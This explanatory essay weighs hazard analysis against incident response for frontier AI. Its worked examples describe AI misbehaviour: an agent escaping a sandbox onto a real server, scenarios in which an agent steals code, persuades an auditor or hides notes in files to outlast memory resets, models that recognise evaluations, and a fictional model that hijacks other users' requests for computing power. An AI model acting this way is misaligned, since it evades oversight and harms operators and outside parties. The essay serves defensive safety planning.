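# Hazard analysis or incident response: where safety effort on frontier AI should go

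## What hazard analysis and incident response are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the leading systems, and governments have begun to supervise them.

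Companies and governments can spend safety effort on frontier AI in two ways. Hazard analysis, a term from engineering, means working out beforehand what could fail and putting safeguards in place. It is an old discipline, and according to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. Incident response, a term from computer security, means building the capacity to notice a failure, stop it and repair the damage. Both draw on the same budgets and often on the same staff.

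### One internal test, from design to repair

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a new agent, how well it can break into computer networks. Staff plan an internal test in which they will put the agent and a mock company network in a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from other systems) and instruct the agent to get into the mock company's database. The agent will need extra software, so the staff leave one connection open for downloads.

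That connection creates a hazard, which is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable, even if no harm has occurred yet. A presentation hosted by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, defines a hazard more strictly, as a state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with some worst-case conditions in the environment. Here the state is an agent with orders to break in and a path to machines outside the sandbox. The worst-case condition might be a real company whose web address matches the one the staff made up.

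A hazard need not involve a broken part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, describes a rental firm in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked well on land, but cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off. The device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

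Ex-ante hazard analysis is a structured way to find a system's hazards and decide on safeguards before the system is trained, tested or released. For the internal test, the staff would list the outcomes they want to avoid, the states that could lead to them, and how each state could arise. They might then decide to copy the necessary software into the sandbox and close the connection. Some engineers use the term more narrowly. The INCOSE presentation limits hazard analysis to finding the scenarios and leaves their removal to "safety engineering". The wider sense is more useful for a question about budgets, because finding hazards doesn't prevent harm unless someone acts on the findings.

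If the staff overlook the connection, and the agent finds it, reaches the internet and logs in to a real company's server, that is an incident. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its intended limits, or nearly does. This would still be an incident if the agent changed nothing on the server, or if a firewall blocked the login at the last step.

What happens next depends on the developer's incident response capacity: the people, tools, plans and legal authority to detect an incident, stop it and repair the damage. In the example, this includes a log of the agent's actions, an engineer on duty who reads the alerts, a switch that cuts the sandbox off, and permission to use it without waiting for a manager. Containment stops the incident from spreading before anyone removes its cause. Here, the engineer cuts the connection and cancels the passwords that the agent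 obtained. If colleagues or customers already use the same agent, the developer may also need a rollback, replacing the deployed model with an earlier version or withdrawing it.

Two intervals measure how well incident response works. Time to detect runs from the start of an incident to its discovery, and time to contain runs from discovery until the incident stops spreading. If the agent gets out at six on Friday evening, and the engineer notices at nine on Monday morning and cuts the connection at eleven, the time to detect is 63 hours and the time to contain is two hours. A weekend shift would have shortened this incident far more than a faster switch, which could have saved at most two hours.

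| Point on the line | What happens in the example | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff choose the sandbox, the tools and the connections | Hazard analysis |
| Eve of the test | Staff check the safeguards and rehearse stopping a run | Hazard analysis and preparation for response |
| During the test | The agent logs in to an outside server and an engineer notices | Detection |
| Hours later | The engineer cuts the connection and cancels passwords | Containment |
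| Days later | Staff close the gap in the sandbox and withdraw the agent if necessary | Removal of the cause, rollback |
| Weeks later | The outside company restores its server and the developer reviews the case | Repair and learning |

Researchers who study natural disasters make a similar distinction. The four-phase model of crisis management in *The Rise of Resilience* (2019) starts with mitigation and prevention, in which a community moves from common-sense awareness of its dangers to a systematic assessment of them. When the danger comes from people who misuse a released model, the work of limiting harm extends well beyond the developer. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides this later work into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against AI-written scam emails, avoidance would mean laws and enforcement that deter scammers, defence better spam filters, and remedy insurance or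 compensation for people who still lost money.

Governments need response capacity too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists criteria for it that include an emergency plan covering AI, exercises with AI scenarios, reviews after incidents and records showing that systems recovered. A government may also hold emergency powers, the legal authority to order a model slowed, suspended or shut down at short notice. Developers see trouble first, and according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), they are the only parties likely to contain, at the earliest stage, an AI system that works against its operators, unless regulators intervene far more than they do now. Some response plans can be borrowed from ordinary computer security, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that existing approaches to incident response do not fit risks particular to frontier AI, such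 as tampering with the data a model learns from.

Response happens after a failure, but most of the spending on it comes before, which the table doesn't show. Someone has to hire the engineer, build the switch and rehearse its use in advance. Hazard analysis and incident response capacity are therefore both investments made before a failure, but hazard analysis requires more foresight. Closing the download connection helps only if somebody thought of that connection, while the switch works against escapes that nobody thought of, provided that somebody notices them in time.

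Two kinds of document record much of the advance work. One is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. For the internal test, it might rest on the claim that the agent cannot reach outside machines, supported by the results of staff attempts to escape the sandbox.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules that match levels of dangerous capability, in areas such as hacking or biology, to required safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares all three and finds them stronger on prevention than on response.

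### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote *Searching for Safety* (1988) about the choice between foresight and recovery, long before frontier AI. Its chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. A ban on the sale of certain drugs is an example. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. Wildavsky's example is a drug industry that can invent new medicines for new diseases.

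The argument began as a defence of risk-taking. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. People learn from errors, Wildavsky argued, so a society that permits none stops learning. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because the analyst has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another, and the money comes out of the reserves people would need for a surprise. Wildavsky still saw a need for foresight, since leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response", and recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and countering the rest as they occurred.

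By 1988 Wildavsky had turned this balance into a rule that depends on whether people can predict the danger and whether they know what to do about it. The sociologist Short (1990) sets out the rule in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when both predictability and knowledge are high. When both are low, resilience is clearly better. When only one is high, he still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a preventive measure may do more harm than good and uses up resources that could have protected health elsewhere. The chapter sets an even stricter test for anticipation, requiring people to know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then to act on that knowledge.

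The internal test contains examples of each combination. Staff can predict that an agent ordered to break in may use an open connection, and they know the remedy, so closing it beforehand is plainly right. They can also predict that a test may mislead them, but they have no reliable remedy. Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier systems recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and no method reliably corrects for this. Wildavsky's rule then favours resilience, so the developer should watch the agent closely after release and keep the means to withdraw it. In the reverse case, staff know how to cut an agent off but cannot predict which flaw in the sandbox it will find. An agent with abilities that no earlier system had may also present dangers that staff can neither predict nor remedy.

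Wildavsky made an exception for irreversible dangers. Wildavsky and Weiner had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that a society on the edge of catastrophe must anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". This exception matters a great deal if some AI failures are irreversible.

Short admired the book but distrusted its conclusion. Wildavsky inferred that because modern life has grown safer, the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that scientists find many hazards only by looking for them, and that much of the improvement in public health depended on extensive monitoring, which governments might never have set up if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences. Short also objected that the theory adds up benefits and harms across society but pays little attention to who suffers from the errors, such as the company in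 the example, which loses its server in a test it never agreed to while the developer learns from the mistake.

The theory is also hard to apply to frontier AI because Wildavsky associated anticipation with slow central regulation and resilience with fast, decentralised trial and error in markets. A developer that analyses its own sandbox is anticipating without a central regulator, while a government that can suspend a model within hours has a highly centralised response capacity. The case against bureaucracy in *Searching for Safety* therefore settles little here. The two conditions, predictability and a known remedy, still apply because they concern the danger itself, regardless of who does the work.

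### Three layers of defence

Wildavsky weighed two strategies against each other, whereas Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg treat them as successive barriers in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They start from human extinction and consider what must fail before it can happen. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that it then grows into a global one that might threaten civilisation. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or rules out recovery, for instance because isolated groups with stored food survive and rebuild.

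The probability *p* that a given risk ends in extinction is then a product of three numbers:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

*c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Because *p* is the product of the three, halving any one of them halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to compare relative improvements. For example, if *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1, the probability of extinction is 0.01. Reducing *c* by 0.1 halves it, which lowers the probability of extinction to 0.005. Reducing *g* by 0.1 cuts it by only a fifth, which lowers the probability of extinction to 0.008.

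Some layers are hardly worth the money for some risks. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, a global catastrophe is nearly certain whatever anyone does in the first hours, so *g* is close to 1 and money does more good when spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, returns diminish, so after the cheap improvements in one layer, the next unit of money does as much good in another. A large budget should then cover all three layers, while a small one may run out before it is worth splitting. The formula leaves out interactions between layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the research that would have produced a cure.

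Their advice on response applies to AI incidents with little change. They recommend detecting incidents early, acting soon after detection, and making plans that the event itself cannot disable. Keeping the instructions for a power cut on a computer would go against the last recommendation, and so would running an AI developer's shutdown procedure on a system that an escaped agent can enter.

In the internal test, prevention is the closed connection, response is the engineer who cuts off the agent after it has reached one outside server, and resilience is the outside company's ability to carry on from its backups. Wildavsky's "resilience" covers both the engineer and the backups. Official usage varies too. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth area of AI safety research, beside risk assessment, development and control, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that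 prevention alone was insufficient. They put incident response under resilience. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), resilience also includes measures that make a shock less likely. A government that announces spending on "AI resilience" could therefore be paying for almost anything from design to repair.

Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how organisations cope with the unexpected, uses the word "resilience" most broadly. *RAG*, a chapter on a method called the Resilience Analysis Grid, defines resilience as a system's ability to keep operating by adjusting before, during or after a disturbance, whether or not the disturbance was expected. It divides this ability into responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning, so resilience here includes anticipation, which Wildavsky contrasted with it. The chapter argues that counting past accidents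 cannot measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does. A developer with no recorded incidents may not have met a hard case yet.

The practical disagreement is over whether a developer or government should put additional money, staff or political attention into finding hazards in advance or into the capacity to stop and repair the failures that get through. No serious developer would put everything into hazard analysis or everything into response, and few of the writers above recommend anything close to that. Mengesha accepts that prevention still comes first for risks to human survival, but argues that the certainty of some failures changes where additional effort does the most good.

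## How hazard analysis works and what it misses

Whether a developer should spend more on hazard analysis depends on how many hazards it finds and whether anyone can tell how many it missed. Engineers have many methods for this, including Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an older one in which they list the ways each part of a system can fail. It helps little when every part works as intended and the harm comes from how the parts interact, as with the anti-theft device on the ferry.

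System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, suits such cases better. Analysts ask who or what keeps the system within safe limits, and how that control could fail. Engineers in aviation, rail, carmaking and defence use it, and a few researchers have tried it on AI.

### The four steps, applied to the internal test

Analysts begin with the losses, which are outcomes the people involved find unacceptable, and describe them without mentioning any cause. For the internal test, the staff might list damage to a real company's computers and a result that misleads them about the agent's abilities. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss. For the first loss, the main hazard is that the agent has a route to machines outside the sandbox. The design constraint is the opposite of the hazard, so the agent must have no such route.

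Next, the staff draw the control structure, a diagram of every controller in the system. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or another AI agent. One set of arrows shows control actions, the commands each controller can give, and another shows feedback, the information that comes back. In the example, a test lead approves the plan, an engineer starts and stops runs, the sandbox software allows or blocks connections, and the agent types commands into the mock network. The engineer gets feedback from alerts and a log of the agent's actions.

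Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. For example, an engineer may believe that the sandbox is sealed, and that model is wrong if somebody left a connection open.

The staff then take the control actions one at a time and check four cases. The controller might fail to give the command, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for too short or too long a time. Any case that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action. Here are the four cases for two of the commands in the test:

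| Case | Staff open a connection for downloads | The engineer cuts the sandbox off |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent lacks a tool, so the test understates its abilities | The agent works on an outside server and nobody stops it |
| Given, and harmful | The connection leads to the whole internet instead of one download server | The cut also stops the log that staff need to trace the agent |
| Wrong time or order | Staff open the connection before they restrict it | The engineer makes the cut on Monday, when the agent got out on Friday |
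| Wrong duration | The connection stays open after the downloads finish | The engineer reconnects the sandbox before anyone has closed the gap |

In the last step, the staff write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would happen or why a correct command would have no effect. For example, the engineer might not make the cut until Monday because the alert arrived on Friday evening in an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. Or the engineer might have read the alert at once but taken it for part of the test, because it showed an address that matched the mock company's. The engineer might also have understood the alert but needed permission from a manager who wanted the results first. The remedies are a weekend shift, mock addresses that cannot exist on the real internet, and written authority for the engineer to stop any run. No component breaks in any of these scenarios,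 so a list of component failures would not include them.

### A trial on an AI research agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the four steps to a more elaborate case, in which an AI company uses an agent to write code and run experiments for its researchers. The agent can change files in the company's code store and open web pages, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The danger is that the agent sends secret code to outsiders. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this set-up, in which a weaker but trusted model watches the agent, a second copy of the agent checks its work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious.

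Mylius listed six losses and followed one of them, the theft of intellectual property. The threat model (an account of who or what might cause harm, and how) supplied 18 hazards, and the analysis pursued the first, in which the agent transmits sensitive data. It produced several unsafe control actions for each command. Mylius chose four as a cross-section, without claiming that they mattered most, and wrote a loss scenario for each:

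- The safety team sees an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because the company wants to finish urgent research and the security staff cannot overrule the research managers.
- A bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nobody has a way to check that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor to approve malicious code. The auditor reads text that the agent wrote, and nobody rotates the auditors, so the agent can build a relationship with one of them.
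- The agent hides notes in small changes to files that it may edit, and reads them after its memory has gone.

Mylius concluded that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence for this is thin. Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so a longer analysis could be expected to add to it. Mylius did not compare STPA with a workshop of good experts, and accepts that other systematic methods might have led to the same causes. The case was a published scenario, not a system in use. Most importantly, Mylius started with the 18 hazards already listed. The trial showed how to get from a hazard to its causes, but for a new technology it is at least as important to find the hazards.

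The best figures on how much work hazard analysis takes come from Google. Mylius reports that two engineers there spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", which is a very good result for less than one person-year of work. But the estimate relies on hindsight, it concerns services whose past failures Google already knew, and one of the two people who reported it, Thomas, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

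Developers of frontier AI could run the same experiment. Mylius examined their safety frameworks in 2025 and found that those explaining how staff look for hazards mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people learn STPA in a few weeks, apply it to a single threat, and compare their findings with the company's existing list. If they recorded their hours, the pilot would also show how much staff time it takes to find each new hazard, which developers need to know to set budgets.

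### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

STPA makes omissions less likely for anything on the diagram, because the analysts ask the same four questions about every command. It doesn't cover anything they leave off. If they forget the server that supplies the downloads, they won't consider what happens when the agent takes control of it.

The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of entities in the diagram. Mylius lists 14 entities in the research agent's surroundings, including the auditor, the monitors and the internet. They form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three, and a failure may need one particular group of three. The auditor's scenario, for example, needs an agent that can persuade, a person open to persuasion and a channel between them.

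A developer could check its list against a published one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a literature review of unanswered questions in the field, cites several taxonomies, or classified lists of AI risks. It repeats a warning from Koessler and Schuett that such lists can seem more complete than they are when there is little data behind them. A taxonomy includes only the risks its compilers thought of, so two lists that agree may both omit the same risk.

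Past incidents are a poor check too. Many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so Ziosi and colleagues expect them to contain the events that drew the most attention, which may not be the most likely or the worst. Even a perfect record would cover only what has already happened. Engineers in older industries know from long experience how their safeguards fail, so American aviation rules can require that a failure serious enough to prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier developers mostly rely instead on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which don't specify how likely any harm is.

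Ziosi and colleagues also classify each open problem by its cause, which helps show where funding would be useful. They find that companies' frameworks focus more on what models can do and tend to do than on the tools, connections and permissions around them. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, so more staff time should help. The open download connection in the internal test is a hazard of the kind that gets less attention.

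Ziosi and colleagues say that events without historical precedent challenge traditional risk management itself, because the standard techniques draw heavily on past cases. They also see no scientific consensus on how to judge safeguards that have hardly been used. And many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their own products, long after its developer has finished the analysis. Applying the same techniques more carefully cannot fix these problems.

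### Estimating the hazards that two teams missed

A second team can at least help the developer estimate how many hazards the analysis missed. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. The method works for any search that two parties carry out independently.

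Suppose two teams analyse the internal test without talking to each other. Team A lists 40 hazards and team B lists 30, and 20 of them appear on both lists. Team B has found 20 of team A's 40 hazards, which is half. If team B is as good at finding hazards in general as it is at finding those on team A's list, then its 30 hazards are half of all the hazards there are. The estimated total *N* is therefore 60:

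*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m* = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of hazards each team found, and *m* is the number both teams found. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unfound.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the lists shared only 15 hazards, the estimated total would be 80, of which the teams would have found 55 and missed 25. Somebody has to decide whether "the agent uses the download connection to reach the internet" and "the download server passes on the agent's commands" are one hazard or two. Deciding five such cases differently would raise the estimated number of missed hazards from 10 to 25.

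The teams must also be independent. Two teams from the same company, with the same training and taxonomy, will tend to find the same hazards, and this overlap makes the estimate too low. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the analysis to save experts' time, but if both teams used the same model, they would also share its blind spots. If the teams specialise, the estimate can be too high. When one studies the software and the other studies the staff, they will find few of the same hazards, even if together they have found nearly all of them.

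Capture-recapture fails for hazards that neither team could imagine. Suppose the agent has an ability that no earlier system had, and 500 hazards follow from it. Neither team lists any of them, so the counts are still 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate is still 60. The estimate of 10 missed hazards covers only what a third team of the same kind might find, given enough time. A developer can use it to decide whether to pay for a third team, but not to rule out unforeseen hazards.

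Anthropic has done something close to a double search, though for incidents that had already happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff searched test records for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three cases. It missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff found a fourth case among them while collecting material for an outside review. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

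The first scan found three cases and the wider one found four, including those three, so the formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean none were missed. But Anthropic knew all four cases when it began the wider scan, so the searches were not independent. The first stage of that scan also selected transcripts by signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed any case that left no such signs.

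### How much assurance Anthropic's analysis gave METR

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed public examples of a developer's analysis of its own models. Its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, consists of eight claims. Three of them are that the models probably have no strong ability to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent several lesser kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

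Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is a claim of completeness and the hardest of the eight to support with tests. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or gain dangerous abilities suddenly as they grow larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and the training meant to align the models with human intentions.

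They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves, so the review is an informed judgement of the report's argument. They accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the reasoning. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none.

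The value of hazard analysis depends heavily on why a developer accepts a model's risk. If the risk is low because staff found the hazards and installed safeguards that work, those safeguards should give a more capable successor some protection. But when the risk is low because the model cannot do much harm, the protection ends with the first model that can, and the speed of AI progress determines how soon that happens.

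METR had relied partly on models' limited capabilities before, when it agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed little risk of sabotage.

It is becoming harder to show that the limits still hold. A security blogger's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that the tests no longer show how much they have improved. METR's reviewers had extensive access to private data for their November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

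The blogger also describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous material. Nobody at the company noticed the gap for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it and changed its rating of one chemical and biological risk as a result. In STPA terms, the company's process model was wrong. Its staff believed that a control was working and received no feedback to the contrary.

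### What an incomplete analysis is still good for

An incomplete list is still useful, partly because some safeguards work whatever the cause. Suppose the staff of the internal test know one trick for escaping from a sandbox. A filter against that trick stops only that trick. Removing the download connection also stops its variants and any method the agent invents during the test, because they all need a route out. This safeguard, called isolation, acts on the hazard itself, which is the agent's ability to reach outside machines, so the staff don't need to know how the agent would have used it.

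Least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires, has the same advantage. An agent whose only password is for one test database can damage only that database, whether the cause is a bug, a malicious instruction or an aim of its own.

These safeguards reduce the problem of completeness, because a system has far fewer dangerous states than ways of getting into them. Mylius's analysis had 18 hazards, each linked to many unsafe control actions, and each action can have several loss scenarios. Even for a new kind of agent, a team has a fair chance of listing most of the dangerous states but almost no chance of listing every way into them. It should therefore focus first on the hazards and on safeguards that act on them directly.

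Isolation has drawbacks and gaps. An agent without downloads or web access is less useful, and loss of productivity is one of the six losses in Mylius's analysis. A sandbox also can't protect an auditor from persuasion if the auditor has to read what the agent writes. Isolation can also fail if nobody checks it. In Anthropic's four cases, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents as partly a failure of operational security. An analyst who asked how an offline test could come online might have caught the error, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

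Analyzing hazards early also often takes less work than repairing failures later. Mylius points to evidence from software engineering that the cost of fixing a defect rises steeply the later someone finds it. The staff can redesign the sandbox in an afternoon before the test, but after an escape they also have to deal with the outside company and its lawyers. The second analysis takes less work too, because the control structure for one internal test needs only a few changes for the next.

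The people who respond to incidents can also use the results directly. Each loss scenario describes a failure in enough detail for staff to decide in advance what should alert them (a trigger) and what they will do about it (a playbook, or written sequence of steps). The table starts from Mylius's four scenarios and adds a possible trigger and first step for each:

| Loss scenario | Possible trigger | Possible first step |
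|---|---|---|
| Staff delay a shutdown to finish urgent research | An alert of attempted theft stays open for more than ten minutes | The engineer on duty shuts the agent down without asking the research managers |
| The agent keeps its memory after a reset | A test phrase from before the reset reappears afterwards | Staff suspend the agent and review its separate tasks as one long session |
| The agent persuades the auditor | A second auditor rejects work that the first approved | Staff withdraw the code and recheck the first auditor's other approvals |
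| The agent hides notes in permitted files | The agent makes many small edits unrelated to its task | Staff freeze the files and restore an earlier copy |

Without the analysis, a team would probably have prepared for the attempted theft, but it would have been less likely to plan for an auditor whose approvals it could no longer trust.

Mylius recommends that companies share their loss scenarios with governments, which could base response plans and exercises on them. The control structure also helps during an incident because it shows who can stop what. This is most useful when staff have to bring in a senior manager or an official who has never seen the system.

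After an incident, investigators can use the same diagram for a related method, Causality Analysis based on Systems Theory, which others have applied to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. They add what they learn to the hazard analysis. Mylius argues that a prior analysis would speed up the response to an AI incident, but gives no example of an AI developer that has tried it.

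Playbooks cover only the failures that someone foresaw. An engineer facing an unfamiliar escape can still take general steps, such as cutting the connection, and an up-to-date control structure shows where to apply them.

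## Detecting, containing and rolling back an incident

Computer security teams handled incidents long before frontier AI, and most follow a similar sequence of steps. The best-known version is in the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its steps are preparation, detection, analysis, containment, removal of the cause, recovery and a review, which is used to improve preparation for the next incident.

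In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). According to the new edition, incidents were fairly rare in 2012 and teams usually recovered within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so teams should share lessons as they learn them. The new edition also gives fewer instructions, because the details change too quickly for a single document. The older steps are still a clear way to follow one incident from start to finish.

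### What an hour is worth

If an incident does harm at a steady rate, the total harm *H* is the rate multiplied by the hours until somebody stops it:

*H* = *r* × (*d* + *q* + *c*)

Here *r* is the harm per hour, *d* is the time to detect the incident, *q* is the time staff take to decide what to do, and *c* is the time they take to do it. The time to contain is *q* + *c*.

In a hypothetical incident, a customer-service agent starts copying private files to a public website after an update, at ten an hour. Staff notice after 72 hours, take 4 hours to decide what to do and need 1 hour to cut the agent off. By then it has exposed 770 files. The table shows what the developer would gain by halving each interval. The last column uses the same intervals for a malicious program that starts on one machine and doubles the number of machines it has infected every twelve hours.

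| Improvement | Total hours | Files exposed | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 770 | 85 |
| Staff cut the agent off in half the time | 76.5 | 765 | 83 |
| Staff decide in half the time | 75 | 750 | 76 |
| Staff detect the incident in half the time | 41 | 410 | 11 |

Halving the time to detect saves 36 hours, while halving the last step saves half an hour, because detection takes up most of the total. In both columns an hour saved is worth the same at any step, so a developer should compare how much effort it takes to save one at each step. If its monitors raise the alarm within minutes but a committee has to approve every shutdown, it should start by shortening the approval step.

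The formula assumes that stopping the agent stops the harm. If the agent publishes every file in the first minute, a faster response does not reduce the harm.

### Preparation

Leadership pays for the response team and decides who may shut down an important service. Incident handlers write the response procedures, using past incidents and the hazard analysis, and lawyers check the contracts with customers and suppliers. NIST advises handlers to keep a jump kit (a portable case with a laptop, software and backup devices) and not to borrow from it.

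For a frontier model, the jump kit would include an earlier version of the model, servers to run it on, an up-to-date list of everywhere the new version runs, and a tested stop command. A developer would be tempted to borrow from this kit, since the servers reserved for the old model could earn money running the new one.

NIST treats incident prevention as part of preparation, because a team handling too many incidents responds slowly and incompletely. Even an incomplete hazard analysis therefore helps incident handlers by reducing their workload.

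For failures that no playbook covers, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends general severity levels, temporary measures to use during an investigation, and a clear rule about whom to call. It also recommends that AI developers have a security operations centre, a team that watches for trouble around the clock.

### Detection

Detection may be the most difficult task in incident handling, according to NIST. Evidence of an incident comes from automatic alerts, logs, and people inside and outside the organisation. Signs that an incident may happen later are rare, but signs that one may be under way are so common that an organisation can receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day, many of them false.

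Suppose a developer's monitor checks a million agent sessions a day, ten of which contain a real incident. It flags nine of the ten, along with one in every thousand harmless sessions, so staff have about 1,009 alerts to read. At ten minutes each, that takes about 168 hours a day, or the work of 21 people. A stricter monitor that wrongly flagged one in ten thousand harmless sessions would need only two or three readers, but it would probably miss more incidents.

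O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the response to the strength of the alert. A weak alert could trigger something mild, such as an extra filter on the model's output, while a shutdown would need strong evidence. This makes false alarms less disruptive, so the developer can use a more sensitive monitor.

AI agents make detection harder in other ways. Xiao, Sun and Chen point out in *AIR* (2026) that whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on intent and context. Copying a file, for example, may be part of the task or a theft. Agents also keep making new plans, which creates new ways to fail, and small side effects can add up over many steps.

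Some AI failures are not security incidents. Under the US legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use, an incident threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or breaks a law or policy. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may do none of these things, and a security team looking for intruders will see nothing unusual.

Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider can detect an attack sooner than its customers because it can compare events across all of them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has the same advantage. However, it sees the model's inputs and outputs, while the damage may appear only in a customer's systems.

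### Analysis

Handlers next work out whether the incident is real, what it affects, how it started and how bad it could become. They compare the logs with a record of normal activity and prioritize incidents by the likely damage and the effort needed to recover. NIST recommends that handlers call someone more senior if the person responsible doesn't respond within a set time, perhaps fifteen minutes. Handlers should also avoid trying to identify the attacker, which can take a long time and distracts them from stopping the damage.

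It may be unclear whether an AI incident involves an attacker. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a fictional "Model D" with internet access has been on sale for a week. From one in the morning, about 15 per cent of its answers have nothing to do with the questions, and the share rises to 30 per cent over the next hour. Once users mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit restricts the model to essential customers.

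The night staff study the strange answers and conclude by five o'clock that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the playbook lets the team leader shut the model down without them. The staff discover only afterwards that the model itself was responsible. A user had asked one copy to develop an antiviral drug, and that copy had hijacked other customers' requests to get more computing power.

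The wrong diagnosis did no damage, because a shutdown stops both a hacker and a misbehaving model. Blocking a suspected hacker's account might have left the model running. When handlers are unsure of the cause, they should choose a measure that works under every explanation they still consider plausible.

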